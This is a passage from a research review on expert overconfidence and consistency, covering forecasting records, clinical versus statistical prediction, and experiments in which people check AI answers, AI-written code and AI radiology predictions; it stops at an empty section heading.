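Experts were more consistent than students in every field that had both groups, but they were not more accurate overall. The first finding is the strongest support so far for the claim that experts are more consistent, although the measure of consistency is indirect. Kaufmann and colleagues also cite an earlier review by Ashton of studies in which professionals judged the same cases twice. The two sets of judgments correlated 0.78 on average and 0.73 in medicine, so professionals are fairly consistent but far from perfectly so.

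Accuracy varied much more between fields than consistency did. In psychology, the extreme case, experts had a consistency of 0.85 but an accuracy of only 0.10. They mainly predicted violence by patients or prisoners and judged from polygraph charts whether someone was lying. According to the lens model figures, the cues were informative but the experts gave them the wrong weights.

That explanation may be too harsh on the psychologists and their colleagues. *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models* (Kaufmann and Wittmann, 2016) lists the number of cues and cases in each study. Three of the four expert tasks in psychology had 17 cues for 33 cases or 19 cues for 40 cases. A weighted sum of 19 irrelevant cues would reproduce 40 random answers with a correlation of about 0.7. Unless the original researchers allowed for this, their estimates of both the experts' consistency and the cues' value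 are inflated.

The students' slightly higher accuracy across all fields is weak evidence that expertise is useless, because the two groups mostly faced different tasks. The students' tasks were more predictable. The best weighted sum of the cues correlated 0.77 with the outcomes in the students' tasks, compared with 0.68 in the experts' tasks. When Kaufmann and colleagues corrected for measurement error, the students' lead disappeared (0.46 for students, 0.47 for experts). Only one study gave both groups the same tasks, and it compared two expert weather forecasters with two students.

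The same data show how much accuracy judges lose by being inconsistent. Bootstrapping replaces each judge with a model that applies the judge's own weights with perfect consistency. Across all tasks, the average correlation with the outcomes was 0.39 for the judges and 0.46 for their models. At these correlations, if two cases differ in outcome, the judge ranks them correctly about 63% of the time and the model about 65%.

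In their larger set of 35 studies and 52 tasks, Kaufmann and Wittmann again found an average gain of 0.07. They count 42 tasks in which the model beat the judge, but that number seems to include ties. The gains they list, rounded to two decimal places, are positive for 35 tasks, zero for six and negative for 11.

Experts gained only 0.03 in accuracy from the model, while novices gained 0.12. These gains understate how much inconsistency reduces accuracy, because the model also leaves out any of the judge's knowledge that a weighted sum can't capture. Based on the average components from 2013, inconsistency lowers accuracy by about 0.07 for experts and 0.15 for students, while the judges' extra knowledge raises it by about 0.05 for experts and 0.02 for students. For experts, that knowledge offsets roughly 70% of the loss from inconsistency.

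Kaufmann and Wittmann call the evidence on expertise inconsistent, because a second analysis, which corrected for measurement error, put the gain at 0.22 for experts and 0.17 for novices. The columns in that analysis appear to be swapped. Its uncorrected figures are 0.13 for experts and 0.02 for novices, but the 2013 components give the opposite:

experts: 0.57 × 0.68 − 0.37 = 0.02

students: 0.69 × 0.77 − 0.40 = 0.13

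Here the first number is the quality of the judges' weights, the second is the predictability of the task, and the third is the judges' accuracy. The uncorrected figures for the separate fields are also reversed wherever there were both experts and students. With the labels corrected, both analyses show that novices gain more than experts from a model of their own judgments, as we would expect if novices are less consistent.

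The corrected analysis also gives an overall gain of 0.23, about three times the uncorrected gain of 0.07. This is too high, because it subtracts the judges' uncorrected accuracy (0.39) from the models' corrected accuracy (0.62). Using the judges' corrected accuracy (0.45) reduces the gain to 0.17. An organisation has to work with imperfect measurements, so the uncorrected 0.07 is a better guide to what it would gain in practice.

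### Clinicians and statistical formulas

A statistical formula should predict better than a model of the judge, because it takes its weights from past outcomes, while the model copies the judge's weights, including the bad ones. In Kaufmann and colleagues' data, the best weighted sums correlated 0.73 with the outcomes, almost twice the judges' figure. But those sums were fitted to the same outcomes they were meant to predict, an advantage that a formula in practical use doesn't have, because it must predict new outcomes.

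Direct comparisons show a much smaller advantage for statistical methods. *The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project* (Ægisdóttir, White and colleagues, 2006), an earlier part of the same project as Spengler's review, compared mental health practitioners' predictions with those of statistical methods. It calculated 92 effect sizes from 67 studies spanning 56 years. Statistical methods were "somewhat" more accurate overall. In the most rigorous studies, which supplied 48 of the effect sizes, their advantage was 13%.

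If Ægisdóttir and colleagues used the same conversion as Spengler and colleagues, this 13% is again a gap of about six percentage points. The formula's advantage over a clinician would then be the same as a more experienced clinician's advantage over a less experienced one. The formula's advantage varied with the type of prediction, the kind of formula and the amount of information available. It was 17% for violent or criminal behaviour, according to Palo Alto University's *What Do Recent Meta-Analyses Reveal About the Comparison of Structured Professional Judgment*.

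*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) reached a similar result from 136 studies of health and behaviour. Formulas were about 10% more accurate than clinicians on average, and did substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis. Even a formula that only matches a clinician may be worth using, since it is cheap and always gives the same answer for the same inputs.

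*Are risk assessment tools more accurate than unstructured judgments* (2024) is a meta-analysis of 31 studies, covering 45,673 judgments, that directly compared the tools with unaided judgment. The tools predicted violent, sexual and general offending better, even after the researchers accounted for the risk of bias in the studies. The age and quality of the older studies therefore do not seem to explain the formulas' advantage, at least for predictions of offending.

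### Experience, consistency and confidence together

The reviews suggest that experience improves consistency more than accuracy. Suppose experience raises a judge's consistency from the students' 0.71 to the experts' 0.83 but leaves the weights the judge gives to the cues at the average for all judges. By a rough calculation, the judge's correlation with the outcomes would rise by only about 0.05 in a task of average predictability. Experience could therefore produce a small gain in accuracy, like the one Spengler and colleagues found, without people learning anything new about which cues matter.

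The reviews also give little reason to choose a clinician by confidence or experience. Choosing the more confident of two clinicians identifies the more accurate one about 55% of the time, and choosing the more experienced does so about 53% of the time. Testing clinicians on cases with known outcomes would measure their accuracy directly.

None of these reviews gives a pooled estimate of the difference in overconfidence between experts and novices. One cannot be calculated from Miller and colleagues' correlation, and Aiyer and colleagues did not combine effect sizes. The claim that expertise makes overconfidence worse therefore depends on individual experiments, whose results conflict.

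## Records of professional forecasts

Forecasting records let researchers compare the predictions experts make as part of their jobs with what later happened. Economists whose predictions guide banks and companies also have more at stake than most participants in an experiment. *Surveys of Professionals* (Clements, Rich and Tracy, 2022) describes the leading American and European surveys of professional forecasters. These surveys collect probabilities as well as best guesses, and publish the data so that other researchers can compare forecasters' confidence with their accuracy.

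Most records cannot show whether expertise increases overconfidence, because they lack a matched group of novices who answered the same questions at the same time. The review *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* found surprisingly few comparisons even with skilled generalists, and in some of them the experts had goals besides accuracy. A bank's economist, for example, might prefer a bold forecast that clients will remember.

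### Economists' forecasts

The US Survey of Professional Forecasters began in 1968, and the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia now runs it. Its respondents are economists who forecast as part of their work, many of them at large banks and corporations. Each quarter they assign probabilities to several ranges for figures such as economic growth. A respondent might give a 20% chance of growth between 0 and 1%, a 50% chance of growth between 1 and 2%, and a 30% chance of growth between 2 and 3%.

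In *Overprecision in the Survey of Professional Forecasters*, Campbell and Moore examined 16,559 of these forecasts. According to a summary by Gaskell, the economists gave the range they favoured an average probability of 53%, but the outcome fell inside it only 23% of the time. They had several ranges to choose from, so 23% is a better result than it would be on a yes-or-no question, but it is still 30 points below their stated confidence.

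If the forecasters' probabilities and their actual errors both follow a normal distribution centred on the favoured range, these percentages can be converted into the size of the errors. A range that holds 53% of the probability has its edges 0.72 standard deviations from the centre. Because the range caught only 23% of outcomes, its edges lie 0.29 standard deviations of the actual errors from the centre. The errors were therefore roughly 2.5 times as large as the forecasters expected.

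*Professional forecasters can't forecast* (The Irish Times, 2024) reports that forecasters who were 100% confident were right only about two-thirds of the time. The newspaper assumes that ordinary investors would be much more overconfident, but the survey included none, so it provides no evidence for this.

Psychology & Psychiatry Journal's *Study Results from University of California Berkeley Update Understanding of Psychology* (2024) reports that Campbell and Moore found little sign of optimism among the forecasters. To guard against chance findings, they split the data in half, looked for patterns in one half and gave priority to those that also appeared in the other. The average of the economists' forecasts was usually closer to the outcome than an individual forecast, because some economists guessed too high and others too low.

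Gaskell reports that more experienced forecasters were more often right but also more prone to overconfidence, which offset their greater accuracy. The finding does not show whether the gap between confidence and accuracy stayed the same or widened with experience, and only a wider gap would support the claim that expertise makes overconfidence worse. The forecasters who stay in the survey for years may also differ from those who leave.

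### How far ahead economists look

The same survey's record is more favourable at short range. In *Are Professional Forecasters Overconfident?* (Liberty Street Economics, 2024), Marco Del Negro, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, analysed its forecasts of growth and inflation from 1982 to 2022. He estimated a smooth probability distribution from each forecaster's answers and divided the forecast's squared error by the variance of that distribution. A ratio of 1 means errors were as large as the forecaster expected, and a higher ratio means overconfidence.

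For forecasts one to two years ahead, the average ratio was between 2 and 4. The ratio compares squared errors, so the errors themselves were roughly 1.4 to 2 times as large as expected. For forecasts less than a year ahead, the ratio fell below 1, so the economists were slightly more accurate than they thought. The estimates are imprecise, and for growth, overconfidence is clear only at the longest horizons, seven and eight quarters ahead. For inflation, chance could explain the differences from 1 at every horizon. But the general pattern remains when Del Negro leaves out the COVID-19 period.

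This looks like the hard-easy effect outside the laboratory. Forecasting next year's growth is much harder than forecasting the current year's growth in the fourth quarter, when most of the year is over. As in the experiments, the forecasters did not adjust their confidence enough for the difficulty.

Both studies found overconfidence, but their estimates of its size differ. The estimate of 2.5 from Campbell and Moore's averages is larger than any of Del Negro's, even though Campbell and Moore's data include short-range forecasts. The studies cover different years and score the forecasts differently, and Del Negro reports that the method of estimating uncertainty makes a big difference at long horizons. Overconfidence at long range is therefore better established than its size. At short range, forecasters are too cautious on average, but some may still claim certainty too readily.

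The economists also disagreed about how uncertain the future was. In forecasts of the next year's growth, the most confident economists' forecasts had a standard deviation below 1 percentage point in most years, while the least confident economists' forecasts often had one above 2. With a central forecast of 2% and a normal distribution, a standard deviation of 1 implies a 90% range from about 0.4% to 3.6%. A standard deviation of 2 implies a range from about −1.3% to 5.3%, which includes both a recession and a boom.

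An economist who gives a narrower range might know more than the others. Del Negro tested this in a second article, *Can Professional Forecasters Predict Uncertain Times?* (Liberty Street Economics, 2024), by measuring how closely differences in stated uncertainty matched differences in error. A coefficient of 1 would mean that forecasts with 50% more uncertainty also had errors 50% larger, while 0 would mean no relationship.

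The coefficient was close to 0 for growth more than five quarters ahead and between 0.2 and 0.5 for inflation at longer horizons. For both variables at three quarters or less, it was statistically indistinguishable from 1. Del Negro found that, within the same survey, forecasters who were surer about growth at long horizons were no more accurate than the others. Results were similar when the same forecasters were followed over time. They did not foresee turbulent periods more than a year ahead, but they recognised when they were in one. A confident long-range forecast of growth therefore deserves no more weight than a hesitant one, though at short range differences in confidence do indicate differences in accuracy.

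### Why forecasters stay too sure

Professional forecasters see their mistakes, so they have a chance to learn from them. *Learning to be overprecise* (2024) examines more than 40,000 confidence intervals from the ZEW Financial Market Survey, a regular poll of finance professionals in Germany. The intervals were too narrow throughout the 20 years of data, and the group did not improve. Individuals narrowed their ranges after a hit and widened them after a miss, but they did not adjust enough.

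Forecasters can adjust their ranges in the right direction after each result and still be poorly calibrated. Suppose a forecaster narrows the range by 1% after each hit and widens it by 1% after each miss. The width settles only when the hit rate is near 50%. To reach 90%, the forecaster would have to widen the range by nearly 10% after each miss, because hits would be nine times as frequent. *Learning to be overprecise* finds that the data fit self-attribution bias, the tendency to credit successes to skill and blame failures on bad luck. Someone who thinks this way has little reason to make large adjustments after a miss. Feedback works better in some fields, and *Weather forecasts become more important for reducing mortality as the climate warms* cites earlier research that found weather forecasters well calibrated.

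Economists may also put too much trust in what they alone know or believe. Suppose public information points to growth of 2%, an economist's own analysis points to 4%, and the analysis deserves a weight of 20%, so the best forecast is 2.4%. An economist who gives the analysis a weight of 50% will forecast 3%, and will also give too narrow a range because they think the analysis is more precise than it is. If many economists do this with different private information, their forecasts will be too scattered and too confident.

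Several studies find evidence of this habit in survey data. In *Overconfidence in Private Information Explains Biases in Professional Forecasts*, Adam, Kuang and Xie (2025) fitted several models of how people revise their beliefs to the American survey, and every model showed strong overconfidence in private information. In *Belief Distortions and Macroeconomic Fluctuations*, Bianchi, Ludvigson and Ma compared survey forecasts with those a machine-learning algorithm made from public data. Every type of respondent, including professionals, gave too much weight to their own judgment, which counts against the idea that expertise creates the habit.

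Researchers infer overconfidence indirectly, from how forecasters revise their forecasts. Broer and Kohlhas, in *Forecaster (Mis-)Behavior*, found that professionals revise too much, so that when they raise a forecast, the outcome tends to fall short of the new figure. Overconfidence in their own information can explain this, but forecasters may also make large revisions strategically, to attract attention.

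Forecasts from different institutions can still be very similar. A column in the Butler Eagle describes a study by Reifschneider and Tulip, who compared forecasts from the Federal Reserve, the Congressional Budget Office and two surveys of mainly private economists between 1996 and 2015. The forecasts were close together and differed little in accuracy. This is consistent with the evidence that individual forecasters rely too much on their own views, because averaging a survey hides the differences among its respondents. The similarity also means that agreement among these institutions was little protection against a shared mistake.

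### Political experts

The psychologist Philip Tetlock followed political and economic experts for almost 20 years and published the results in 2005. He collected about 28,000 forecasts from 284 people, according to Advisor Perspectives' *Bold, Confident and WRONG* (2016). Collins writes in *Expert Political judgment* that the experts typically had a doctorate and averaged 12 years' experience. For each question they rated the likelihood of three outcomes, such as a government losing strength, keeping its position or growing stronger at the next election.

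The experts barely beat a rule that gave each outcome a one-in-three chance. Overconfidence can wipe out the benefit of real knowledge, so this result doesn't prove that they knew almost nothing. A common way to score such forecasts is to add up the squared differences between the probabilities and what happened, counting the actual outcome as 1 and the others as 0. The table scores three invented forecasters this way, and lower scores are better.

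| Forecaster | Probabilities given to the three outcomes | How often the favourite occurs | Average score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Equal chances | 33%, 33%, 33% | No favourite | 0.67 |
| Informed but overconfident | 80%, 10%, 10% | 55% | 0.69 |
| Equally informed and calibrated | 55%, 22.5%, 22.5% | 55% | 0.60 |

The overconfident forecaster picks the right outcome far more often than chance but scores worse than someone who always gives equal probabilities. Tetlock scored calibration separately from discrimination, which is high when forecasters give high probabilities to events that happen and low probabilities to those that don't.

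Unlike most forecasting records, Tetlock's included novices. The experts outperformed Berkeley undergraduates, but they were no more accurate in their own specialty than on other subjects, and those with more years of experience did no better. Collins concludes that subject knowledge adds more to confidence than to accuracy. If so, this is some of the best evidence that specialising inflates confidence, because it compares educated professionals inside and outside their own fields. But in the experiment on students and IT professionals, people's ranges for their own topic were at least as reliable as those for the unfamiliar one. That experiment asked about existing facts, which subject knowledge helps people estimate, whereas political events may depend so much on chance that further study makes an expert's account more detailed but no more predictive.

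Forecasters' thinking style made more difference to their accuracy than their credentials did. Tetlock borrowed Isaiah Berlin's distinction between hedgehogs, who apply one big idea to everything, and foxes, who combine many smaller ideas and distrust grand theories. Foxes scored better on both calibration and discrimination, so their advantage did not come only from making more cautious forecasts.

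Foxes also changed their minds more when events surprised them. Tetlock compared how far experts revised their beliefs with how far their own earlier probabilities implied they should. Foxes moved about 59% of the way and hedgehogs 19%. If the evidence called for a drop from 80% to 40%, a typical fox would drop to about 56% and a typical hedgehog only to 72%. Many experts also remembered giving the actual outcomes higher probabilities than they had, which makes it harder to learn from a wrong forecast.

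Tetlock did not assign people to be foxes or hedgehogs, so the difference does not prove that teaching people to think like foxes would improve their forecasts. Forecasters can be fairly well calibrated on political questions, though. Moore, Swift and Minster found in *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* (2017) that forecasters' confidence roughly matched their accuracy in a later geopolitical tournament.

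### Forecasts of the COVID-19 pandemic

In *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?*, Recchia, Freeman and Spiegelhalter (2021) asked 140 British experts and 2,086 British laypeople the same questions early in the pandemic. Almost all were surveyed between 7 and 12 April 2020. The researchers defined experts by occupation. Most were statisticians, mathematical modellers or clinicians, and only 19 were epidemiologists. Because some laypeople had found the instructions hard to follow, the researchers also compared the experts with the quarter of laypeople who scored highest on a numeracy test.

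Participants gave a best guess of what each of four quantities would be at the end of 2020, and a range they thought had a 75% chance of containing the answer. The table gives the median guess and the share of each group whose range contained the answer.

| Question | Outcome | Experts' median guess | Laypeople's median guess | Experts' hit rate | Numerate laypeople's hit rate | All laypeople's hit rate |
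| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deaths in the UK | 75,346 | 30,000 | 20,000 | 36% | 16% | 10% |
| Infections in the UK | 6.4 million | 4 million | 250,000 | 40% | 12% | 8% |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections, worldwide | 4.55 | 10 | 50 | 42% | 10% | 10% |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections, UK | 11.8 | 9.5 | 40 | 57% | 27% | 20% |

A well-calibrated person would capture three of the four outcomes on average. The median expert captured two, and the median layperson captured none, even among the most numerate. Averaged over the questions, the hit rate was about 31 percentage points too low for experts, 59 for numerate laypeople and 63 for all laypeople. The experts were clearly overconfident, and the laypeople were about twice as overconfident on this measure.

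This is strong evidence against the claim that expertise always makes overconfidence worse, but it concerns one event. Recchia and colleagues calculated total infections by dividing the number of deaths by an estimated British fatality rate, and used the same rate to score the last question, so an error in that rate would affect the scores on both questions. The experts were also volunteers from social media, so they may not represent their professions.

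Laypeople may have done especially badly on infections and fatality rates because they were thinking of confirmed cases. In April 2020 the count of confirmed cases left out most infections, which made the disease look deadlier than it was. Experts were more likely to know this. Their advantage was smaller on total deaths, where the typical expert was off by a factor of 2.5 and the typical layperson by a factor of 3.8.

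Experts also agreed with one another more on some questions than on others. On the British fatality rate, the typical expert's guess was 47% away from the group's median, compared with 88% for laypeople. On the number of deaths, the typical guess was 50% away for both groups, and numerate laypeople agreed slightly more closely, at 40%. The threat assessors similarly agreed about separate details but not about the overall risk. A forecast of total deaths likewise combines the fatality rate with guesses about how the virus will spread and how governments and the public will react.

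The experts expected more total deaths and infections than the public did, but far fewer deaths per infection.

In the United States, pooling experts' forecasts made them more dependable, which is useful when nobody knows in advance which expert will do best. *An expert judgment model to predict early stages of the COVID-19 pandemic* averaged individual experts' probabilities, and the pooled forecast ranked in the top half of the individual forecasts on 36 of 44 questions.

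### Domain experts and superforecasters

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament compared domain experts with superforecasters, whose skill is forecasting itself. Between June and October 2022, 169 participants answered questions about artificial intelligence (AI), climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. The organisers identified the experts from their publications and work history. By mid-2025 the answers to 38 of the 172 questions were known, and the results appear in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

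Experts answering questions in their own domains were about as accurate as superforecasters. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by 0.18 standard deviations, a gap that could be due to chance. Members of the educated public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, at about the third percentile.

Individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. Such questions favour these rules and make the overall scores a weak test of whether anyone can foresee a sharp break. Taking the median of participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, with weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule.

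AI progress did break sharply from what participants expected. The table gives the probabilities that each group assigned to what happened.

| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score on MATH, a test of mathematics problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU, an exam covering many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
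| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

One unlikely outcome does not prove that a forecaster was overconfident, because events with a 10% chance should happen a tenth of the time. These four outcomes were also far from independent, since general advances in AI raised performance on all of them. They are therefore closer to one large surprise than to four separate ones. If they had been independent, the probability of all four would have been about 1 in 500 by the experts' figures and 1 in 32,000 by the superforecasters'. Both groups underestimated the pace of AI progress, but the experts underestimated it by much less.

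Experts were less accurate than superforecasters on climate technology. Their median forecast for the 2024 price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 per kilogram, while superforecasters expected $4.50 and the actual price was $7.50. Experts also expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year. Superforecasters expected 0.32 million, and the actual figure was 0.01 million. Although the two groups had similar overall scores, the experts expected faster change than the superforecasters in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology.

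The experts also gave higher estimates of long-term danger. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median expert put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6% and the chance of a catastrophe at 20%. The median superforecaster's figures were 1% and 9%. The experts' estimates were more extreme if we measure from a base rate near zero, which conflicts with the idea that experts give less extreme judgments, but the superforecasters' were more extreme if we measure from 50%. We can also learn little about novices from this comparison, because superforecasters are highly skilled.

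Selection may explain part of the gap between the experts and the superforecasters. Readers of the announcement pointed out that 42% of the experts, but only 9% of the superforecasters, had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which is unusually concerned with such risks. About half the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, so the experts who remained may have been especially committed to the subject.

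*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion barely changed either side's views, despite rewards for persuasive arguments. Participants who were most worried about AI made especially extreme forecasts about the distant future, but not about the next few years. Karger and colleagues suggest that people search more freely for evidence that confirms their views when they are unlikely to be embarrassed by a wrong forecast soon. This explanation fits the pattern, but the worried participants could still be right, since a danger can be small in the short run and large in the long run. Short-term accuracy can't settle the matter either, because it was almost uncorrelated with participants' estimates of long-term risk.

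## Experiments in which people review automated decisions

A forecaster starts from a blank page, but a reviewer starts from the system's answer and has to decide whether to change it. Review adds accuracy only if the reviewer fixes more errors than they introduce. Suppose a system is right on 90 of 100 cases, and a reviewer fixes 4 of its 10 errors but spoils 6 of its correct answers. The final score is

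90 + 4 − 6 = 88

and the organisation would have done better without the reviewer.

### When overruling pays

This reviewer can tell good answers from bad ones to some extent. They overruled 40% of the system's errors and less than 7% of its correct answers, so they were six times as likely to overrule the system when it was wrong. They still did harm, because the correct answers outnumbered the errors by nine to one. If a is the system's accuracy, h the share of its errors that the reviewer fixes and f the share of its correct answers that the reviewer spoils, review raises accuracy only when

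h / f > a / (1 − a)

The ratio has to exceed 3 for a system that is right 75% of the time, 9 at 90% and 99 at 99%. A reviewer who improves the results of a mediocre system can therefore worsen those of a more accurate successor while working the same way. Some organisations may accept lower accuracy. A clinic might tolerate several extra false alarms for each additional cancer it finds, but it should weigh the harm from both kinds of error instead of counting right answers.

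A reviewer's resolution matters more here than their average confidence. Suppose three reviewers each disagree with the same system on 20 of its 100 cases. Each reviewer is right in 8 of those 20 cases, and the system is right in the other 12.

| Reviewer | Confidence when the reviewer is right | Confidence when the system is right | Action | Final score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Overconfident, no resolution | 95% | 95% | Always overrules | 86 |
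| Calibrated, no resolution | 40% | 40% | Never overrules | 90 |
| Overconfident, good resolution | 95% | 85% | Overrules only when more than 90% sure | 98 |

The reviewer in the bottom row is badly overconfident, averaging 89% sure but right only 40% of the time. With a suitable cutoff, they are still the only one of the three who improves on the system. Finding that cutoff requires cases with known outcomes, and without it this reviewer would also overrule the system every time and score 86. Good calibration keeps the reviewer in the middle row from making the results worse, but it doesn't improve them.

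Reviewers may overrule correct answers because they trust their own judgment too much, or accept wrong ones because they trust the system too much. Psychologists call the second tendency automation bias. A reviewer who accepts an error might have made the same mistake alone, so the clearest evidence of automation bias comes from people who first answer correctly without help and then switch to the system's wrong answer.

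### Reviewers without special expertise

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) found both failures when they asked 192 people recruited online to judge an AI model's answers. The questions covered medicine, two areas of law and Lojban, an invented language, and few participants knew much about any of them. Each person answered four two-option questions, first alone and then after a conversation with the model. They knew the model was right most of the time. The model had answered three of each person's four questions correctly when asked directly.

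The conversations raised participants' accuracy from about 55% to 71%, but accepting the model's direct answer every time would have scored 75%. The published figures show where the four points went. Participants reached the right answer on 72 of the 192 questions that the model had got wrong, and the wrong answer on roughly 100 of the 576 that it had got right. Per 100 questions, that is

75 + 9 − 13 = 71

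The reviewers were about twice as likely to depart from a wrong answer as from a right one. To avoid lowering accuracy, they needed to be three times as likely, because the model was right 75% of the time. The 72 successes slightly overstate the reviewers' skill, because in 20 of them the model's responses during the conversation included arguments for the right answer.

Half the participants first read the model's arguments for both answers. They did better than the others on questions the model had got wrong, but the planned tests showed no overall benefit.

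More time and effort did not solve the problem. In a second experiment, 106 freelancers each answered 48 such questions, researching each one online for about 20 minutes after seeing the AI's answer. The research made them surer of that answer even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the habit of seeking and favouring evidence for what one already believes. A person who confirms a few of the claims in a long answer may come to trust its conclusion as well. The freelancers scored 73% or 74%, depending on whether they also received AI-written suggestions for what to research, while the AI alone scored 75%.

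Ten other people did the research without seeing any AI answers and also averaged 73%. Their scores varied more, with a standard deviation of 12 points compared with 4 to 6 for those who saw the AI's answers, and the best two beat all 106 freelancers. Ten people are too few to establish much, but the pattern suggests that seeing an AI's answer moves the scores of both strong and weak judges closer to the AI's.

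In an earlier experiment, people who saw an AI's suggestions were well calibrated on average but less accurate than if they had always taken its top suggestion. *Combining uncertainty information with AI recommendations supports calibration with domain knowledge* (Subramanian, Canfield and colleagues, 2023) reports that 201 online participants identified plants and animals in photographs. The AI's ranked suggestions raised their accuracy from 36% to 54% and their confidence from 43% to 57%, so overconfidence fell from 7 points to 3. Always taking the top suggestion would have scored 59%. Participants who also saw the AI's probability for each label scored 57%, against 52% for those who did not. Confidence hardly differed between these two groups, which suggests that the probabilities helped people choose between answers without making them feel surer.

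These results are typical of tasks where the system is the better judge. Recchia and colleagues describe a meta-analysis of 106 experiments in which people working with AI did worse, on average, than whichever of the two was better alone. The combination usually did better than either alone when the people were more accurate than the AI, and worse than the AI alone when the people were less accurate.

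### Confidence while checking an AI agent's work

Software developers increasingly review code that an AI agent has written and tested by itself. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied this kind of review with 36 people, who each completed six short Python programming tasks. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, failed the automatic checks in two, and in the other two contained an error that the checks did not catch (a silent defect). Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions. They could read the code, run it on their own examples, question the agent and edit its work.

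Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with usable results. In 34 of the 43 failures (79%), they rated their confidence in the finished code at 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence was 4.3 after successes and 4.1 after failures in the first round of tasks, and 4.2 and 3.9 in the second. The success rate for individual tasks ranged from 8% to 75%, while confidence stayed about the same. The ratings would have been very little help in choosing which programs to check again.

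In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did at least one check beyond the compulsory ones, so laziness does not explain the failures. Many of these checks, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent whether its code was right, could not have exposed the error. One program ignored refunds when it added up a customer's charges, and a test with an equal charge and refund would have revealed the fault at once. Participants produced evidence of a defect in 35 cases but did not recognize what it meant in 5 of them.

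Time spent was a better sign of success than confidence was. Participants spent 10.8 minutes on average when they resolved a silent defect and 5.8 minutes when they did not, though part of the extra time presumably went into repairing the code. They also rated their checking as more thorough when they succeeded (4.1 out of 5, against 3.5). Asking reviewers what they checked may therefore be more useful than asking how sure they are.

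After the first round, participants learned how their programs had performed. Their success rate on silent defects rose from 28% to 51%, but their confidence barely changed. A visible failure also seemed to make people briefly more alert. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after such a failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct program came in between. Only six people contributed to the second figure, so the effect may not be real.

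Most participants were not experts. Six called themselves beginners, 23 intermediate and 7 advanced, and these groups fixed 17%, 39% and 57% of the silent defects. Confidence did not fall in proportion to experience, so the beginners were probably the most overconfident. That contradicts the idea that skill inflates confidence, although the groups were very small and people rated their own skill. The result also depends on which defects Dissanayake and colleagues planted. Their success rates count only missed errors, so they do not show the net effect of review. Experience does not guarantee good calibration. Dissanayake and colleagues cite a 2026 study which found that programmers judged AI-written assertions (statements that test whether a program works) poorly and overconfidently.

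### Radiologists who underweight good advice

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest of these experiments with professionals. In it, 227 radiologists read chest X-rays from past patients, with or without an AI's predictions and with or without the patient's clinical history. They gave a probability for each abnormality and said whether it needed treatment or follow-up. Some read X-rays from the same 60 patients under all four conditions, at least two weeks apart, so that Agarwal and colleagues could see how the AI changed a radiologist's judgment of the same case.

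Seeing the clinical history improved the radiologists' accuracy on average, but seeing the AI's predictions did not, even though the predictions were more accurate than those of 78% of the radiologists. The AI used only the X-ray, so the radiologists could have outperformed it by combining its predictions well with the clinical history.

The radiologists moved their probabilities towards the AI's predictions. AI assistance improved their judgments when the AI was confident and worsened them when it was uncertain. The assistance also improved judgments when the radiologists were unsure and worsened them when the radiologists were confident.

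To explain this pattern, Agarwal and colleagues compared the radiologists with someone who combines evidence perfectly. In simplified form, their model is

log(final odds) = b × log(strength of the AI's evidence) + d × log(own odds)

To judge perfectly, a radiologist would give a weight of 1 to both their own opinion and the AI's evidence, and would count only the part of that evidence they did not already know. In the model that best fitted the data, the radiologists gave the AI's evidence too little weight relative to their own opinion. They also treated the two as independent, although both were based on the same image.

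An invented case shows how someone can give advice less than full weight and still be misled by it. A radiologist sees a shadow that favours disease by 4 to 1, but the patient's history favours health by 5 to 1. If disease and health were equally likely beforehand, the odds of disease are 4/5, or a probability of 44%. The AI's estimate is also 4 to 1, but it is based only on the same shadow, so it adds no evidence and the probability should stay at 44%. A radiologist who counts the shadow again at full strength gets odds of 3.2 to 1, or 76%. One who gives the AI half weight (b = 0.5) multiplies the odds by 2 instead of 4 and gets 62%, which is still enough to wrongly change the diagnosis from "no" to "yes".

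The harm comes from radiologists counting the same evidence twice, as people also do with overlapping cues. Underweighting the AI would not have caused harm by itself, because a radiologist who uses only part of some new information still gains from it.

The radiologists' training with the AI included 50 example cases and information about its accuracy, and only 16% said afterwards that they thought it inaccurate, so distrust does not seem to be the main reason for the underweighting. One limit of the experiment is that it measured accuracy by agreement with the average opinion of five specialists, because many chest conditions have no definitive test. Another is that the AI dates from 2019. The experiment also included only professionals, so it cannot show whether expertise made the underweighting worse.

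Other research suggests that underweighting AI advice is widespread. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) reports it both in its own experiment and in the radiologists' data. It also describes a study in which AI helped people of low ability more. Among people of equal ability, the benefit depended on whether they judged that ability correctly, since people who overrate their own answers keep too many of them.

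A 2019 study by Logg, Minson and Moore provides more direct evidence that expertise matters. According to Subramanian and colleagues, experts in the study relied too little on advice from algorithms, which made them less accurate. But Subramanian and colleagues also cite two studies in which people who were overconfident in their own abilities were more likely to adopt an algorithm's advice, so overconfidence does not always lead people to overrule algorithms.

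### Experts who accept bad advice

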